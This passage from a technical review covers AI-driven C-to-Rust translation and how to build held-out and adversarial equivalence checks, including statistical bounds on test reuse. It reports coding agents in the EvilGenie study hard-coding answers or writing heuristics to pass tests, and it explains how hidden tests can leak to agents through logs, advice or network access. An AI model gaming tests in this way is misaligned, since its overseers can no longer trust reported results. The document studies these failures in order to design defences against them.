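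Another nine crash when a piece of input is missing or when the text is not valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for Unicode text. A C string can hold almost any bytes, but a Rust `String` has to be valid UTF-8. A program that reads its input into a `String` and does not handle a failed read therefore crashes on a file in an older encoding that the C version would have processed. The last three of the 26 differ in how they print NaN (the value for an undefined numerical result), handle long lines, or shift a negative number.

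The benchmark's tests passed the 26 translations because their inputs lacked the strings that expose the defects, not because the tests compared the wrong things. When Hassnain ran the harness on 1,129 of the system's recorded test inputs, it found defects only in translations that the system had already rejected. Hiding tests from an agent prevents it from fitting its code to them but doesn't increase their coverage.

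Schesch and Ernst would dispute how much some of these differences matter. In their paper, they call the Rust output "arguably better" in all nine failures they traced to input handling. They may be right about program design, since silently reading `"3.14"` as 3 can hide a mistake. But they prompted the agent to reproduce the C program's incorrect behavior exactly, and by that standard the translations fail. A script that passes padded numbers to the program would also stop working. If the code's owner wants stricter parsing, it is safer to add it after the translation, as a separate change that everyone knows about.

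### Wrong expected answers in AdaTrans

*AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing that a repair loop makes translations less faithful. It used GPT-4o mini to translate C solutions to 104 programming-contest problems into Rust. The loop runs each translation on two or three example inputs, compares the results with recorded answers, and allows up to 20 attempts. A separate fuzzing check then runs the translation on 10 to 200 random inputs per problem and compares its outputs with the C program's.

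Of the 104 translations in one run, 97 passed the examples and 88 also passed the fuzzing check, a generalization gap of almost nine percentage points. Liu and colleagues write that the nine programs that passed the examples but failed the fuzzing check overfit to the examples. This may be too strong, because a translation that is wrong on 30% of inputs still has about a one in three chance of passing three independent tests. Liu and colleagues don't report finding special cases in the nine programs, and they expect that more examples in the loop would reduce the number of such programs.

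The paper is inconsistent about whether the fuzzing inputs were held out. One passage describes a fuzzing suite inside the loop, while another describes the final inputs as independent of the examples. The results fit the second account better, since a loop that ran the fuzzing suite would not have accepted nine programs that fail it.

Hassnain found that the recorded answers for seven problems don't match the C program's output, so the loop's tests reject a faithful translation of any of them. Any of the three defective translations that follow recorded answers could be among the nine programs that passed the examples but failed the fuzzing check.

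AdaTrans's reported successes include none of the three. Its fuzzing check takes the expected outputs from the C program, and AdaTrans counted only one of the nine defective translations as solved. That translation crashes when n = 1, and none of the fuzzing inputs for the problem had n = 1. A second check with a sound oracle can therefore catch defects that the loop's tests encourage, as long as its inputs reach the affected behavior.

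Test feedback also seems to have helped AdaTrans overall. An ablation that stopped the loop as soon as the code compiled, without ever running the examples, solved 47% of the problems on the fuzzing check. Two versions that used the examples but each lacked one of the system's other main components solved 69% and 71%. Each of those two versions also kept a component that the first one lacked, so the examples may not account for the whole difference. Still, a gain of more than 20 points on inputs outside the loop is hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback mainly teaches the model to pass the examples.

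### Did repair cause the errors?

The re-test shows that the checks missed errors, but not that repair caused those errors, because Hassnain examined finished translations without comparing them with the drafts from before repair.

Some of the defects clearly have a cause other than overfitting. The repair loops of His2Trans, RustAssure and PtrTrans run no test inputs, so the eight defects in their translations can't come from fitting the code to tests. The translation of `tail` fails a visible test, which overfitted code would pass. Reading the source of each defect should have revealed any special cases written for tested inputs, but Hassnain describes none.

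Hassnain also reports that checks worked when they compared the outputs fully. The Washington ACTOR's tests rejected every translation whose defect they exposed, and FLOURINE's fuzzer had rejected all six defective files that its developers released as successes. These results offer limited reassurance, because a full comparison is almost certain to reject a wrong translation when the input exposes the defect. They do help show where the checks fell short. Most needed better inputs, and a few needed to compare more of the output or keep better records of what had passed.

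The eleven systems may not represent the other 23. Developers who release their code may be more careful than those who don't, or may have had simpler programs to release. Several of the releases are incomplete. PtrTrans includes the Rust it generated for only one of 16 projects, and SACTOR leaves out the translations behind its main results. Some of the systems date from 2024 and used models that are now far behind the best, so the share of defective translations could be quite different today.

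An assistant based on Claude Opus 5.5 grouped the differing cases into defects, classified them and applied the exclusions. Hassnain, the paper's only author, checked this work by labeling a sample of 12 cases without seeing the assistant's labels. The two sets of labels matched on the cause of all nine defects in the sample and on the class of eight, but differed in two of the 12 cases on whether to count the defect. With a sample this small, the true rate of disagreement about what to count could be from about 2% to 48%.

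The exact totals are therefore less certain than individual defects such as `tail -c 3` printing three lines. They depend partly on judgments about whether an input is ordinary or extreme and whether it breaks an unstated assumption of the C program. None of the systems' developers appears to have published a reply by early December 2026, a few weeks after the paper came out. Hassnain has released the code and results, so the developers can contest any defect by running the two programs on the input that exposes it.

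## Designing held-out equivalence checks

The tests used to score the Washington ACTOR were well hidden, but Hassnain found defects in 26 translations that passed them. A held-out check therefore has to be hidden from the translator and also include inputs on which a wrong translation would fail.

### Who writes the tests, and when

It is best to write held-out tests before anyone has seen the translation, as Reboot did. Tests written later can still find bugs, but their results should be counted separately.

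The translator should not write the tests used to check its own output. In IDEAS, Intel's translator for the TRACTOR program, Arvinte and Cornelius use a single model request to translate a C data structure into Rust, write functions that convert between the two versions, and write tests that convert a value to Rust and back. They warn that the model could write empty converters or tests that always pass. To test whole projects, they use a separate agent in its own container, with access to one C project but no translation. They instruct the agent to cover every branch of the C code through public functions without triggering undefined behavior.

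This agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, wrote tests for 68 C libraries of at most 3,500 lines. Median branch coverage was 91%, and the median cost was $4.20 per library. At that price a project could afford two suites, one for the repair loop and one to hold out. Two suites written by the same model may miss the same cases, so a person or a different model should write the held-out one.

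A translation loop may benefit from test feedback without using the scoring tests. Arvinte and Cornelius first gave IDEAS expert-written tests during translation. The number of projects that passed all their tests rose from 63 to 70 out of 80 with GPT-5.4, and from 73 to 75 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Feedback from agent-written tests worked just as well. Arvinte and Cornelius don't specify which tests scored the runs that used agent-written tests for feedback. If it was the expert-written ones, as the comparison implies, those scores were held-out scores and did not come from fitting the scoring tests.

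### Who must not see them

Schesch and Ernst run the Washington ACTOR in a directory that contains only the C source and its build files, so it can't read the held-out tests directly. A test can also leak through a log, an error message that quotes the expected output, an old copy of the project, or notes that agents share. It can even leak through advice, as when a reviewing agent reads a held-out failure and tells the translator to recheck how it handles pipes. The program that runs the held-out tests should therefore be outside the translation loop and write its logs where no agent in the loop can read them.

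ProgramBench is a benchmark in which an agent writes source code to reproduce a program that it can run but not read. When Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, runs the benchmark, the agent works offline and may not wrap the original program or take it apart. The agent submits source files and a script that compiles them. Vals AI compiles the submission once, then runs each group of hidden tests in a fresh container, so nothing the program writes to disk during one group can help it in the next.

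TRACTOR's evaluators also keep the tests out of the storage that translators can reach. Okhravi and colleagues explain that translators get a network connection if they call an outside language model. Some of TRACTOR's tests are public, so an agent with unrestricted internet access could download them. Limiting the connection to the model's own service is safer.

Developers can also leak information by adjusting a system after seeing its scores. Schesch and Ernst acknowledge that they tuned their prompts on the programs they used for evaluation. On its first attempt at SPHINCS+, the agent supported only one hash function, which broke 127 of the 128 configurations. They then added instructions for projects with many configurations. When they later removed those instructions from a run with Claude Code, the number of TRACTOR cases passed fell from 319 to 204 out of 338. The instructions are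 sensible general advice and contain no test answers, but the developers might not have written them if they hadn't seen the system fail on SPHINCS+. The score of 319 is therefore probably higher than the system would have achieved on a benchmark new to them.

### Inputs of a different kind

Held-out inputs should differ in kind from the visible ones. Randomly splitting an existing test suite leaves the same omissions in both parts. For example, if no test in the original suite has a space before a number, no held-out test will either.

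Held-out tests can combine features that the visible tests exercise separately, as they do in SpecBench. For the utility `tail`, the visible tests could request the last bytes of a file and the last lines of piped input, and a held-out test could request the last bytes of piped input.

Another held-out check is a conformance suite, such as the JavaScript one that Reboot ran on mujs. People with no knowledge of the translation wrote it, and it covers far more of the language than a project's own tests usually do. Such suites exist only for programs that implement a standard, and most are public.

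Edge values are a third source of held-out checks. Farrukh and colleagues tried ORBIT on 13 of the programs that TRACTOR's teams had failed most often. They wrote their own tests for the repair loop and kept the official ones hidden until scoring. ORBIT's translations passed every official test on nine programs. In one of the failures, the C function `pow` calculates with 64-bit numbers but the Rust used 32-bit ones, so results differed slightly on boundary values, though the translation still passed 62.5% of its tests. Another failure was a program that copies its input to its output. The C stops at the first zero byte but the Rust continues, and the translation passed 75% of its tests. The official tests could have accepted both translations if they had not included boundary values and zero bytes.

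Fresh random inputs are the easiest held-out tests to create, because running the original C program on them gives the correct outputs. A random generator starts from a number called a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same inputs. If the evaluators choose the seed only after the translation is final, nobody can know the inputs in advance. However, changing the seed doesn't add inputs that the generator is unable to produce. For example, the million random strings used to test Syzygy's translation of Zopfli could not have included an empty file.

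The check also has to compare enough of what each program does. A TRACTOR test for a complete program records the program's arguments, input and environment variables, along with its printed output, error messages and exit code. A newer format also records every file the program creates, changes or deletes. Tests for library functions compare the data each function returns or modifies.

### What a clean run proves

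A translation that is wrong on a share *p* of a generator's inputs passes *n* independent tests with probability `(1 − p)^n`. After a clean run, the same formula gives a 95% upper bound on *p*, the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n`

With 1,000 inputs, the bound is about 0.3%. It applies only to inputs from that generator, in the proportions it produces them.

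The formula also requires a generator that doesn't change during the run. Many fuzzers adapt as they run, by saving any input that reaches new code and making variants of it. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) use the chance that the next input reaches new code as an upper bound on the risk that remains after such a fuzzer finds nothing. For a fuzzer that doesn't adapt, a standard estimate of that chance is the number of code paths reached exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. If 100,000 inputs reached 20 paths exactly once each, the estimate is 0.02%. They found that such estimates are much too low for fuzzers that adapt, and proposed corrected ones.

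Even a good estimate of this chance can miss a translation error, because a wrong translation doesn't always take a new path. The function that computes n² instead of the hexagonal number runs the same lines on every input from n = 1 up. For a final measurement, a generator that doesn't adapt is simpler because the 3/*n* bound applies to it directly.

### How reuse wears out a test set

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the test inputs had no influence on the translation. Retrying after a failed test breaks that assumption, even if the tests stay hidden, but it is possible to calculate how much this could weaken the bound.

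Suppose a translation was finished before anyone ran the held-out tests. If its true failure rate is *p* and its measured failure rate on *n* independent tests is *m*, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that *p* exceeds *m* by more than *t* is at most `e^(−2nt²)`.

Now suppose that *b* yes-or-no answers about the held-out tests have reached the loop. If everything else about the loop is fixed, the final translation depends only on those answers. There are `2^b` possible sequences of answers, so there are at most `2^b` possible final translations. The chance that at least one of them has a measured rate more than *t* too low is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, `2^b · e^(−2nt²)`. Setting this equal to a small probability *d* and solving for *t* gives

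`t = sqrt((b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n))`.

With probability at least 1 − *d*, the true failure rate is at most the measured rate plus *t*.

If the final translation passes every test, the same argument gives a tighter bound, limiting *p* to about `(b ln 2 + ln(1/d))/n`. With *b* = 0 and *d* = 0.05 this is the 3/*n* bound again. For 1,000 tests and *d* = 0.05:

| Answers that reached the loop | Most that the true failure rate exceeds the measured one | Upper bound if all 1,000 tests pass |
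|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 points | 0.3% |
| 10 | 7.0 points | 1.0% |
| 100 | 19.0 points | 7.0% |

To get back to 3.9 points after 100 answers, the evaluators would need about 24,000 tests.

These bounds cover the worst case, a loop that uses every answer as efficiently as possible to fit the tests. A model repairing its code will normally overfit much less. But the bounds rest on assumptions that are easy to violate. The tests must be independent draws from one fixed source, the expected outputs must be correct, the loop must get no information about the tests beyond the *b* answers, and the evaluators must set the limit on answers in advance. The 128 SPHINCS+ cases count as far fewer than 128 independent tests because they tend to fail together.

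Under the formula, more detailed reports raise *t* more. A single pass or fail for the whole set is one bit. The number of passes out of 1,000 can take 1,001 values, which is about 10 bits. A list of which tests failed can carry 1,000 bits, enough to raise *t* to 59 points after a single report.

A counterexample leaks more than one bit because it includes the input itself, and a 100-byte input can carry up to 800 bits, not counting the C program's output. It also gives the model enough to write a guard like the one for `" 12"`. If the tests are drawn independently, most of those bits concern only the revealed test, so removing it from the held-out set limits the effect of the leak. But handwritten tests tend to resemble one another, so revealing one can also reveal several others.

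Evaluators can get a tighter upper bound by ending the loop at the first pass. Every earlier answer is then a fail, so ten submissions can lead to only ten different accepted translations instead of 2^10. If the accepted translation passes all 1,000 tests, the upper bound is 0.53% instead of 1.0%. When the test inputs are random, evaluators can also draw a new batch for each submission, since earlier answers contain no information about inputs that hadn't been drawn.

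*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to answer many queries from one held-out set. The method compares the scores on the visible and held-out data. If they are close, it returns the visible score, which reveals very little about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts the query toward a limit on such answers. A loop that doesn't overfit can therefore make many queries. This could work well for comparing the pass rates of several translators. It is less suitable for accepting a single translation as equivalent, because the noise could hide a difference that affects one input in a thousand.

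### A protocol for `tail`

Before the translation of `tail` starts, for example, an author who will have no contact with the loop lists what can vary: counting lines or bytes, counting from the start or the end, reading one file, several files or a pipe, and contents such as an empty file, a zero byte or a last line without a newline. The author writes 300 commands that cover these and builds a generator for random ones. The author then runs the C program to get the expected results and drops any command on which its behavior is undefined. The option `-f`, which waits for new data indefinitely, needs separate timed tests.

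| Set | Contents | What the loop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The project's own tests and 100 of the written commands | Everything |
| Gate | 100 written commands and 1,000 random ones, with a new seed for each submission | Pass or fail, at most five times |
| Final | 100 written commands and 3,000 random ones, with a seed chosen at the end | Nothing |

The author divides the written test commands by combination of features, not at random. For example, `tail -c 3` on a file and `tail -n 3` on piped input could be visible, `tail -c 3` on piped input could be in the gate, and the final set could add commands that read several files or count from the start of the input. During translation, the loop can also generate any input and run the C program on it.

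When the loop marks the translation as finished, it submits the Rust to the gate. The loop ends if the Rust passes. If not, the gate reports the failure without any detail, and the loop has to search for the problem itself. After five failures, the run stops and counts as a failure. With five submissions allowed, a pass on the random commands gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.46% on the rate of mismatches between the C and the Rust.

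Developers who want to know why a submission failed can ask to see one failing command. That command and similar ones then move from the held-out set to the visible set. For example, revealing `tail -c 3` on piped input also moves `tail -c 4` on piped input. An author who has not read the Rust code writes replacements that test other combinations of options and inputs. A log records which tests each person and agent has seen.

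For the final run, the evaluators freeze the Rust code, compile it in a clean container without the C program, choose the seed and run the final set once. If all 3,000 random commands match, the upper bound on the mismatch rate is 0.1% for that generator. The gate's earlier answers don't weaken this bound because they didn't depend on these inputs. The 100 written commands are not a random sample, so the evaluators report how many failed and how, without a bound. If any command fails, they publish that result. The developers can then repair the translation, but the repaired version needs a new final set.

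### Heuristics that pass and hacks that fail

Code can pass even a well-hidden test set without solving the problem. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a setting that made cheating easy. Each agent had ten minutes and could edit everything in its folder, which contained the problem, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that ran them. The researchers randomly held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

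They looked for cheating with the held-out tests, with a check for edits to the test files, and with language models acting as judges. The judges read the problem and the final code but not the tests. A person then reviewed whatever any of these methods flagged. On nine problems the tests themselves were faulty or rejected some correct answers. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4, produced the most varied results on the other 145:

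| Type of solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed some visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Hard-coded answers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |

A heuristic here is code that gives correct output on many inputs but doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, it might solve small cases by brute force and return 0 for all large ones.

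Three heuristics passed every held-out test. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to a poor spread of test cases in the original suite, from which both the visible and the held-out tests came. A held-out set with different kinds of tests might have caught them. The held-out tests also produced false positives. Across all 154 problems and the three agents the researchers compared most closely, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and four of those were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case.

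Most of the hard-coded or heuristic solutions failed the visible tests, so a translation check would reject them anyway. But researchers who want to know how often agents special-case would miss 26 of Claude Code's 33 such solutions if they examined only those that passed the visible tests.

The judges covered both gaps, since they don't depend on test results. On submissions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 as judge caught every known case on the problems with sound tests and raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added little to what the judges caught. The evidence is thin, because there were only 12 confirmed cases and nobody fully reviewed the solutions that no method had flagged. Gabor and colleagues also expect judging to be harder in large codebases than in contest problems.

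Hard-coding was far more common on the nine faulty problems. Codex did it on four, Claude Code on three and Google's Gemini CLI on two. The judges were also less reliable on these problems, with GPT-5 missing two cases and raising two false alarms. A translator could face the same situation if recorded answers contradict the C program, which is another reason to get expected outputs by running that program.

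A judge that reads the translated code can't replace held-out tests. It might recognize a guard for `" 12"` as special-casing, but it may miss an ordinary bug, such as a translation that trims white space and then fails on `"3.14"`, because nothing in that code looks like special-casing. Running the C and the Rust on `"3.14"` exposes the bug.

### How TRACTOR tests its teams

Six teams have been building translators for TRACTOR, DARPA's C-to-Rust translation program, since June 2025. Wallach, who manages the program, says in the talk *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026) that evidence of equivalence is harder to produce than the translation itself. TRACTOR will eventually have to persuade the owners of old C code to abandon it, and many old projects lack good tests.

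Okhravi and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluates the teams independently, release some of the test programs to the teams six months before an evaluation and keep others hidden until it takes place. The translators don't receive the tests for either group, but developers have months to tune their systems on the public programs. If the two groups are equally difficult, comparing a team's scores on them would help show how much it had tuned to the public programs.

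The first evaluation used mostly small programs. According to Farrukh and colleagues, the six teams passed an average of 82.2% of the cases, ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%. DARPA's team later ran six translators on libgit2, a library that implements Git. The benchmark's version has about 100,000 lines of C, and Lincoln Laboratory chose it because it uses all of the second battery's C features in one program.

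Results on libgit2 were much worse than on the small programs. Schesch and Ernst report that their translator, Washington ACTOR, was the only one of the six whose output DARPA's team considered "even close to correct". This is good evidence that their prompts work beyond the programs they had tuned them on, although the account comes from the winners and "close to correct" is not a pass rate. It doesn't show that the other teams had overfitted to the earlier benchmark, because libgit2 is also far larger and harder than the programs in that benchmark.

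At Intel, Arvinte and Cornelius used IDEAS to translate about 112,000 lines of libgit2 and its command-line example with only the compiler's feedback and no tests. The Rust compiled and `git help` worked, but other commands, such as `git blame`, crashed immediately. The translator had left several file operations as empty stubs, which the compiler accepts. They then used a coding agent and about eight hours of a developer's time to repair the code until `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository. Because they had used that command as a visible test during the repairs, its success is weak evidence about the commands they hadn't tried.

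Keeping a test set secret doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training. The original libgit2 and its tests are public, as are the standard Unix utilities and at least one Rust rewrite of them. A model may have seen all of these, and none of that information counts toward *b* in the formula. Lincoln Laboratory modified libgit2 heavily and wrote about half of the second battery's programs specially for it, which makes memorized code and answers less useful. Now that those programs are public too, future models may train on them. For a well-known program such as `tail`, the evaluators would need to write new tests and keep them private, and even then a good score might partly reflect the model remembering an existing Rust version.

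## Searching adversarially for inputs on which C and Rust differ

The held-out checks described so far use inputs chosen without examining the translation, so they may take a long time to reach a rare mistake. A search based on the code of both programs can target the places where they are likely to differ. Li and colleagues built the Singapore ACToR around such a search, which its discriminator agent runs between rounds of translation.

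The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data and a second learns to tell it from real data. The resemblance is loose, because the Singapore ACToR changes the Rust code and the tests from round to round but does not train the model.

### The loop

The system starts with the C program and a few seed tests, 15 per program in the main experiments.

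1. The translator writes a Rust version and repairs it until it passes every seed test.
2. The discriminator reads the C, the Rust and a record of the existing tests. It builds a fuzzer that runs both programs on many inputs, or revises the one from the previous round. It then turns the best mismatches into new tests, normally three per round.
3. A validator checks the new tests. It compiles the C in two ways, for example at two optimization levels, and both builds must give the same output on every test. The Rust must differ from the C on at least one. If the batch fails these checks, the discriminator tries again.
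4. The system adds the batch to the test set and never removes a test.
5. The translator repairs the Rust until it passes the whole set, old tests included.

Steps 2 to 5 normally repeat for ten rounds. If an agent still fails after three retries, the loop moves on. The published pseudocode then adds the discriminator's last batch even if that batch failed the checks. If the real system does the same, a test with an unpredictable result could stay in the set permanently, and no Rust program could pass it reliably.

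Compiling the C twice filters out tests that depend on things like the clock or leftover memory. This filter is weaker than the one Hassnain used, because two builds can agree on an input that triggers undefined behavior. This matters more in an adversarial search, since such inputs easily produce mismatches. Hassnain ran VERT's fuzzer for 30 seconds on each of 36 integer functions known to be defective. It reported a failure in 24, but only six of the failures were real differences on inputs for which the C is well-defined. If a test that relies on undefined behavior enters a set that never shrinks, the translator has to imitate whatever the compiler happened to do.

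### Two rounds on a small program

The Unix utility `basename` prints the last part of a path, so `/usr/lib` gives `lib`. A translator might write its main function like this:

```rust
fn base(path: &str) -> &str {
    path.rsplit('/').next().unwrap()
}
```

This returns whatever follows the last slash. It passes two seed tests, `/usr/lib` and `notes.txt`.

In round 1, the discriminator notices that the C skips any slashes at the end of the path and the Rust doesn't. It writes a fuzzer that joins random words with slashes and sometimes adds extra slashes at the end. From the mismatches it keeps `a/`, `/usr/lib/` and `x//`. The C prints `a`, `lib` and `x`, while the Rust prints an empty line each time. The translator responds by removing the final slashes first:

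```rust
path.trim_end_matches('/').rsplit('/').next().unwrap()
```

All five tests now pass. In round 2, the old fuzzer finds nothing, because every path it generates contains a word. The discriminator rereads the C, finds a branch for paths made only of slashes, and changes the fuzzer to produce them. On `/`, `//` and `///`, the C prints `/` and the Rust prints an empty line. The translator adds the missing rule:

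```rust
fn base(path: &str) -> &str {
    let p = path.trim_end_matches('/');
    if p.is_empty() && !path.is_empty() { return "/"; }
    p.rsplit('/').next().unwrap()
}
```

| Path | C | First translation | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/usr/lib` | `lib` | `lib` | `lib` | `lib` |
| `a/` | `a` | empty | `a` | `a` |
| `/` | `/` | empty | empty | `/` |

In round 1 the translator could instead have special-cased the three new tests. The fuzzer would then have exposed the special-casing in round 2 with a path such as `b/`. The next round can therefore expose special-casing in every round except the last. Each round ends with a repair, so no discriminator examines the final version.

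Real runs follow a similar course. Li and colleagues read the discriminator's logs for ten programs and found 127 edits to the fuzzer. In 94, the agent moved the search to a different kind of input, as in round 2 above. In another 22, it concentrated the search around a mismatch it had just found. The other 11 were unrelated to finding mismatches. On the utility `fold`, neither the inherited fuzzer nor its first revision found a mismatch, but the next revision exposed four. Weiss and colleagues' loop would have recorded a success when the first search ran out of time.

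### Results on six utilities

Li and colleagues measured correctness most directly on six Unix utilities (`printf`, `expr`, `fmt`, `test`, `join` and `csplit`) of 303 to 528 lines each. For each utility, they hand-wrote at least 60 held-out tests, which execute 89% of the C lines on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the translations passed 89.2% of these tests at first and 98.2% after ten rounds.

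A stronger model without the loop reached 94.7%, about 60% of the same gain. Newer models may therefore make fewer errors for the loop to correct, but they may also search better. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for C to Rust Translation*, the first version of the paper, compares the loop with a single agent that had only the seed tests. The loop raised the pass rate from 79.3% to 92.1% with Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, but only from 84.1% to 86.8% with the smaller GPT-5 mini in a simpler agent tool.

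Varying one setting at a time gave these results with Sonnet 4.5:

| Setting | Held-out pass rate | Cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 15 seed tests, ten rounds, three new tests per round | 98.2% | same |
| One seed test | 94.9% | about 6% lower |
| One new test per round | 94.7% | about 14% lower |
| Five new tests per round | about 99.6% | 29% higher |
| Twenty rounds | about 99.6% | 2.1 times as high |

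The second ten rounds added only 1.4 percentage points, or about five tests if the six suites have 360 in total. Adding two more tests per round gained as much for far less money. Li and colleagues used these held-out tests to compare settings, so the 98.2% may be slightly too high, though the effect should be small with so few settings.

The default run cost $211 for all six programs, or about $35 each. Without the fuzzer, the discriminator had to find mismatches by reading code and trying inputs by hand, and the run cost $240, so the fuzzer saved more than it cost to write.

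The loop can also improve another system's translation. When Li and colleagues applied it to Rust produced by C2SaferRust, the pass rate rose from 76.3% to 92.9%.

### The comparison with coverage

The larger experiment used 57 utilities, averaging 492 lines each, from BSD, a family of Unix systems. They came without tests, and writing thorough suites for all of them by hand was not feasible, so Li and colleagues compared the Singapore ACToR with a baseline by running each system's translations on the tests the other had generated.

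The baseline is a similar loop of two agents, with the same seed tests, the same number of rounds and three new tests per round. Its second agent, however, looks for tests that run more lines of the C rather than for inputs on which the Rust is wrong. The Singapore ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the baseline's tests, while the baseline's translations passed 58.4% of the Singapore ACToR's tests.

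The baseline is also cheaper, at $95 for the six smaller utilities, so the lower spending might explain some of the difference. To test this, Li and colleagues extended the baseline to 25 rounds on those six programs, raising its cost to $220. Even with the extra rounds of coverage-guided testing, the baseline still passed just 75 of the Singapore ACToR's 177 tests (42.4%), while the Singapore ACToR, after ten rounds and $211, passed 425 of the baseline's 447 (95.1%).

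On the six utilities, the baseline's tests executed more lines of the C code than the adversarial tests did, yet its translations did worse. One reason is that a test reveals something to repair only if the Rust code fails it. The baseline's agent writes tests from the C code alone, so many of them may pass immediately and lead to no changes, whereas a valid adversarial batch always contains at least one failure.

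Line coverage also counts a line as covered after one run, whatever the values were. The baseline's instructions require each batch to raise coverage, which pushes the agent toward the few lines not yet run, often code that handles rare failures. Trying new values on lines that have already run, including those that do most of the computation, doesn't count toward that requirement.

Some translation mistakes don't correspond to any line of the C code. A C version of `basename` can print a file name in an old text encoding without any code to handle that encoding. A Rust version that reads its arguments with the standard function `std::env::args` crashes on the same name, because that function accepts only valid Unicode. A coverage report on the C code would not point to the problem, but an agent that reads the Rust code might notice it.

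In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Bug Detection?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models wrote tests from the correct version of a method, models with higher branch coverage also caught more bugs (a correlation of 0.86). Among test suites written by the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. The second result is more relevant to the Singapore comparison, where one model wrote both sets of tests from a C program that counts as correct. Coverage may help to show which model writes better tests, but it is a weak predictor of which of one model's suites will find a bug.

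The same study shows why the discriminator needs the C program as its oracle. When a model saw only the buggy version of a method, it sometimes wrote a test that expected the buggy result. In one case, a faulty text-comparison method treated "abc" as different from the same three letters stored in another type of object, and the model wrote a test that expected them to differ. The Singapore discriminator routinely reads faulty Rust, but it can't make this mistake because the C program supplies every expected output. It can still choose poor inputs to test.

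### Why the cross-tests exaggerate the difference

The 95.1% and 58.4% scores come from two different kinds of test. The baseline's tests only had to reach new lines of code. The adversarial tests were included because an earlier Rust version failed them. The model that wrote that version also wrote the baseline's Rust, so the baseline probably contains many of the same mistakes. The Singapore ACToR had already repaired its own code to handle those inputs. Two equally good translations could therefore get very different scores in this comparison.

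A fairer comparison runs two translations on the same tests, which neither has seen. The ablation on the six utilities makes this possible, because it includes a version of the loop without the fuzzer:

| Translation | Passed on the coverage baseline's tests | Passed on tests from the loop without the fuzzer | Passed on tests from the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage baseline | its own tests | under 40% | under 40% |
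| Loop without the fuzzer | 90% | its own tests | 71% |
| Full loop | 94% | 73% | its own tests |

The middle column of results compares the full loop with the coverage baseline on adversarial tests that are new to both. The full loop passes 73% and the baseline less than 40%. The right-hand column shows a similar difference for the loop without the fuzzer, which passes 71%. Adversarial search therefore improves the pass rate on these hard inputs by more than 30 percentage points. The fuzzer itself makes little difference to correctness, since the two loops' pass rates are close and come from different tests.

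The full loop's translations pass 98.2% of the hand-written tests but only 73% of the inputs that a second search found against a different translation. The small gain after ten rounds may therefore mean that the hand-written tests could detect few of the remaining errors, rather than that few errors remained.

An earlier experiment on the 57 utilities supports the view that these scores depend heavily on the tests. The baseline passed 75.0% of the adversarial tests in that experiment, which used Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 58.4% with the newer Sonnet 4.5. The newer model's discriminator probably found harder inputs, since the model is unlikely to be a worse translator, but Li and colleagues also changed the system between the two experiments.

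*ACE* (2026) describes a training method in which one model alternates between solving programming problems and writing inputs meant to break the solutions. On a two-dimensional map of test similarity, these adversarial tests and the ordinary ones formed separate clusters. A failure rate on adversarial tests is therefore a poor estimate of how often users would encounter an error. It is more useful for comparing translations or finding bugs.

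### When the search finds nothing more

After ten rounds, the set contains 45 tests, all of which the translator has seen. Passing them shows that the repairs worked on those inputs, but the 30 adversarial tests were no longer held out once they entered the loop. Judging the finished translation requires a separate set of tests that neither agent has read.

*Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) describes a system in which an agent improves a program against a frozen set of adversarial tests and uses a second, "held-out regression" set to check that its changes haven't broken anything else. The agent decides when to run this check and can use the result to choose its next step. Each result the agent sees therefore makes the held-out tests less reliable as a final measurement.

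An unsuccessful search can also mean that the discriminator misses the same cases as the translator. If a model writes Rust that mishandles file names that aren't valid Unicode, it may also write a fuzzer that never generates such names. Random inputs may not help, because the same model designs the generator.

Using different models for the two roles might help. *Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests that break it, and the resulting code scored higher on average than when a single model did both. The gain may not come from removing shared blind spots, because training can also reward a single model for writing itself easy tests. The training also used general programming tasks. A more direct experiment would run the Singapore loop with two unrelated models and check the results on one hand-written test set.

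Li and colleagues have also so far tested the method only on single-threaded command-line programs that give the same output every time. They left out 12 of the 69 BSD utilities because these were trivial, needed special privileges or equipment, or could damage the test environment. Inputs to command-line programs are mostly text and files, which an agent can easily write and a script can pass to both versions.

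A library function may instead take pointers, nested data structures or other functions as arguments, and the harness has to build equivalent values in both languages, which can easily go wrong. *RustAssure* (2025) reports that FLOURINE's fuzzer passed only 10 of 31 compiled functions because it kept crashing, while RustAssure's symbolic tool found 25 of the 31 equivalent. In a test on 20 buggy functions, the fuzzer failed on 14 because it did not support an argument's type. An agent could write a separate harness for each library. Arvinte and Cornelius had an agent write tests for 68 C libraries, so more engineering may solve the problem, but the harnesses could also contain mistakes.

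### Successors in 2026

Several of the same researchers later built Reboot, which Wang and colleagues describe as building on the Singapore ACToR's line of work, for programs about ten times as large. But none of Reboot's agents is assigned to search for new mismatches. Adding a discriminator to do this would be a natural next experiment, since it might have found many of the differences that Reboot's held-out tests exposed.

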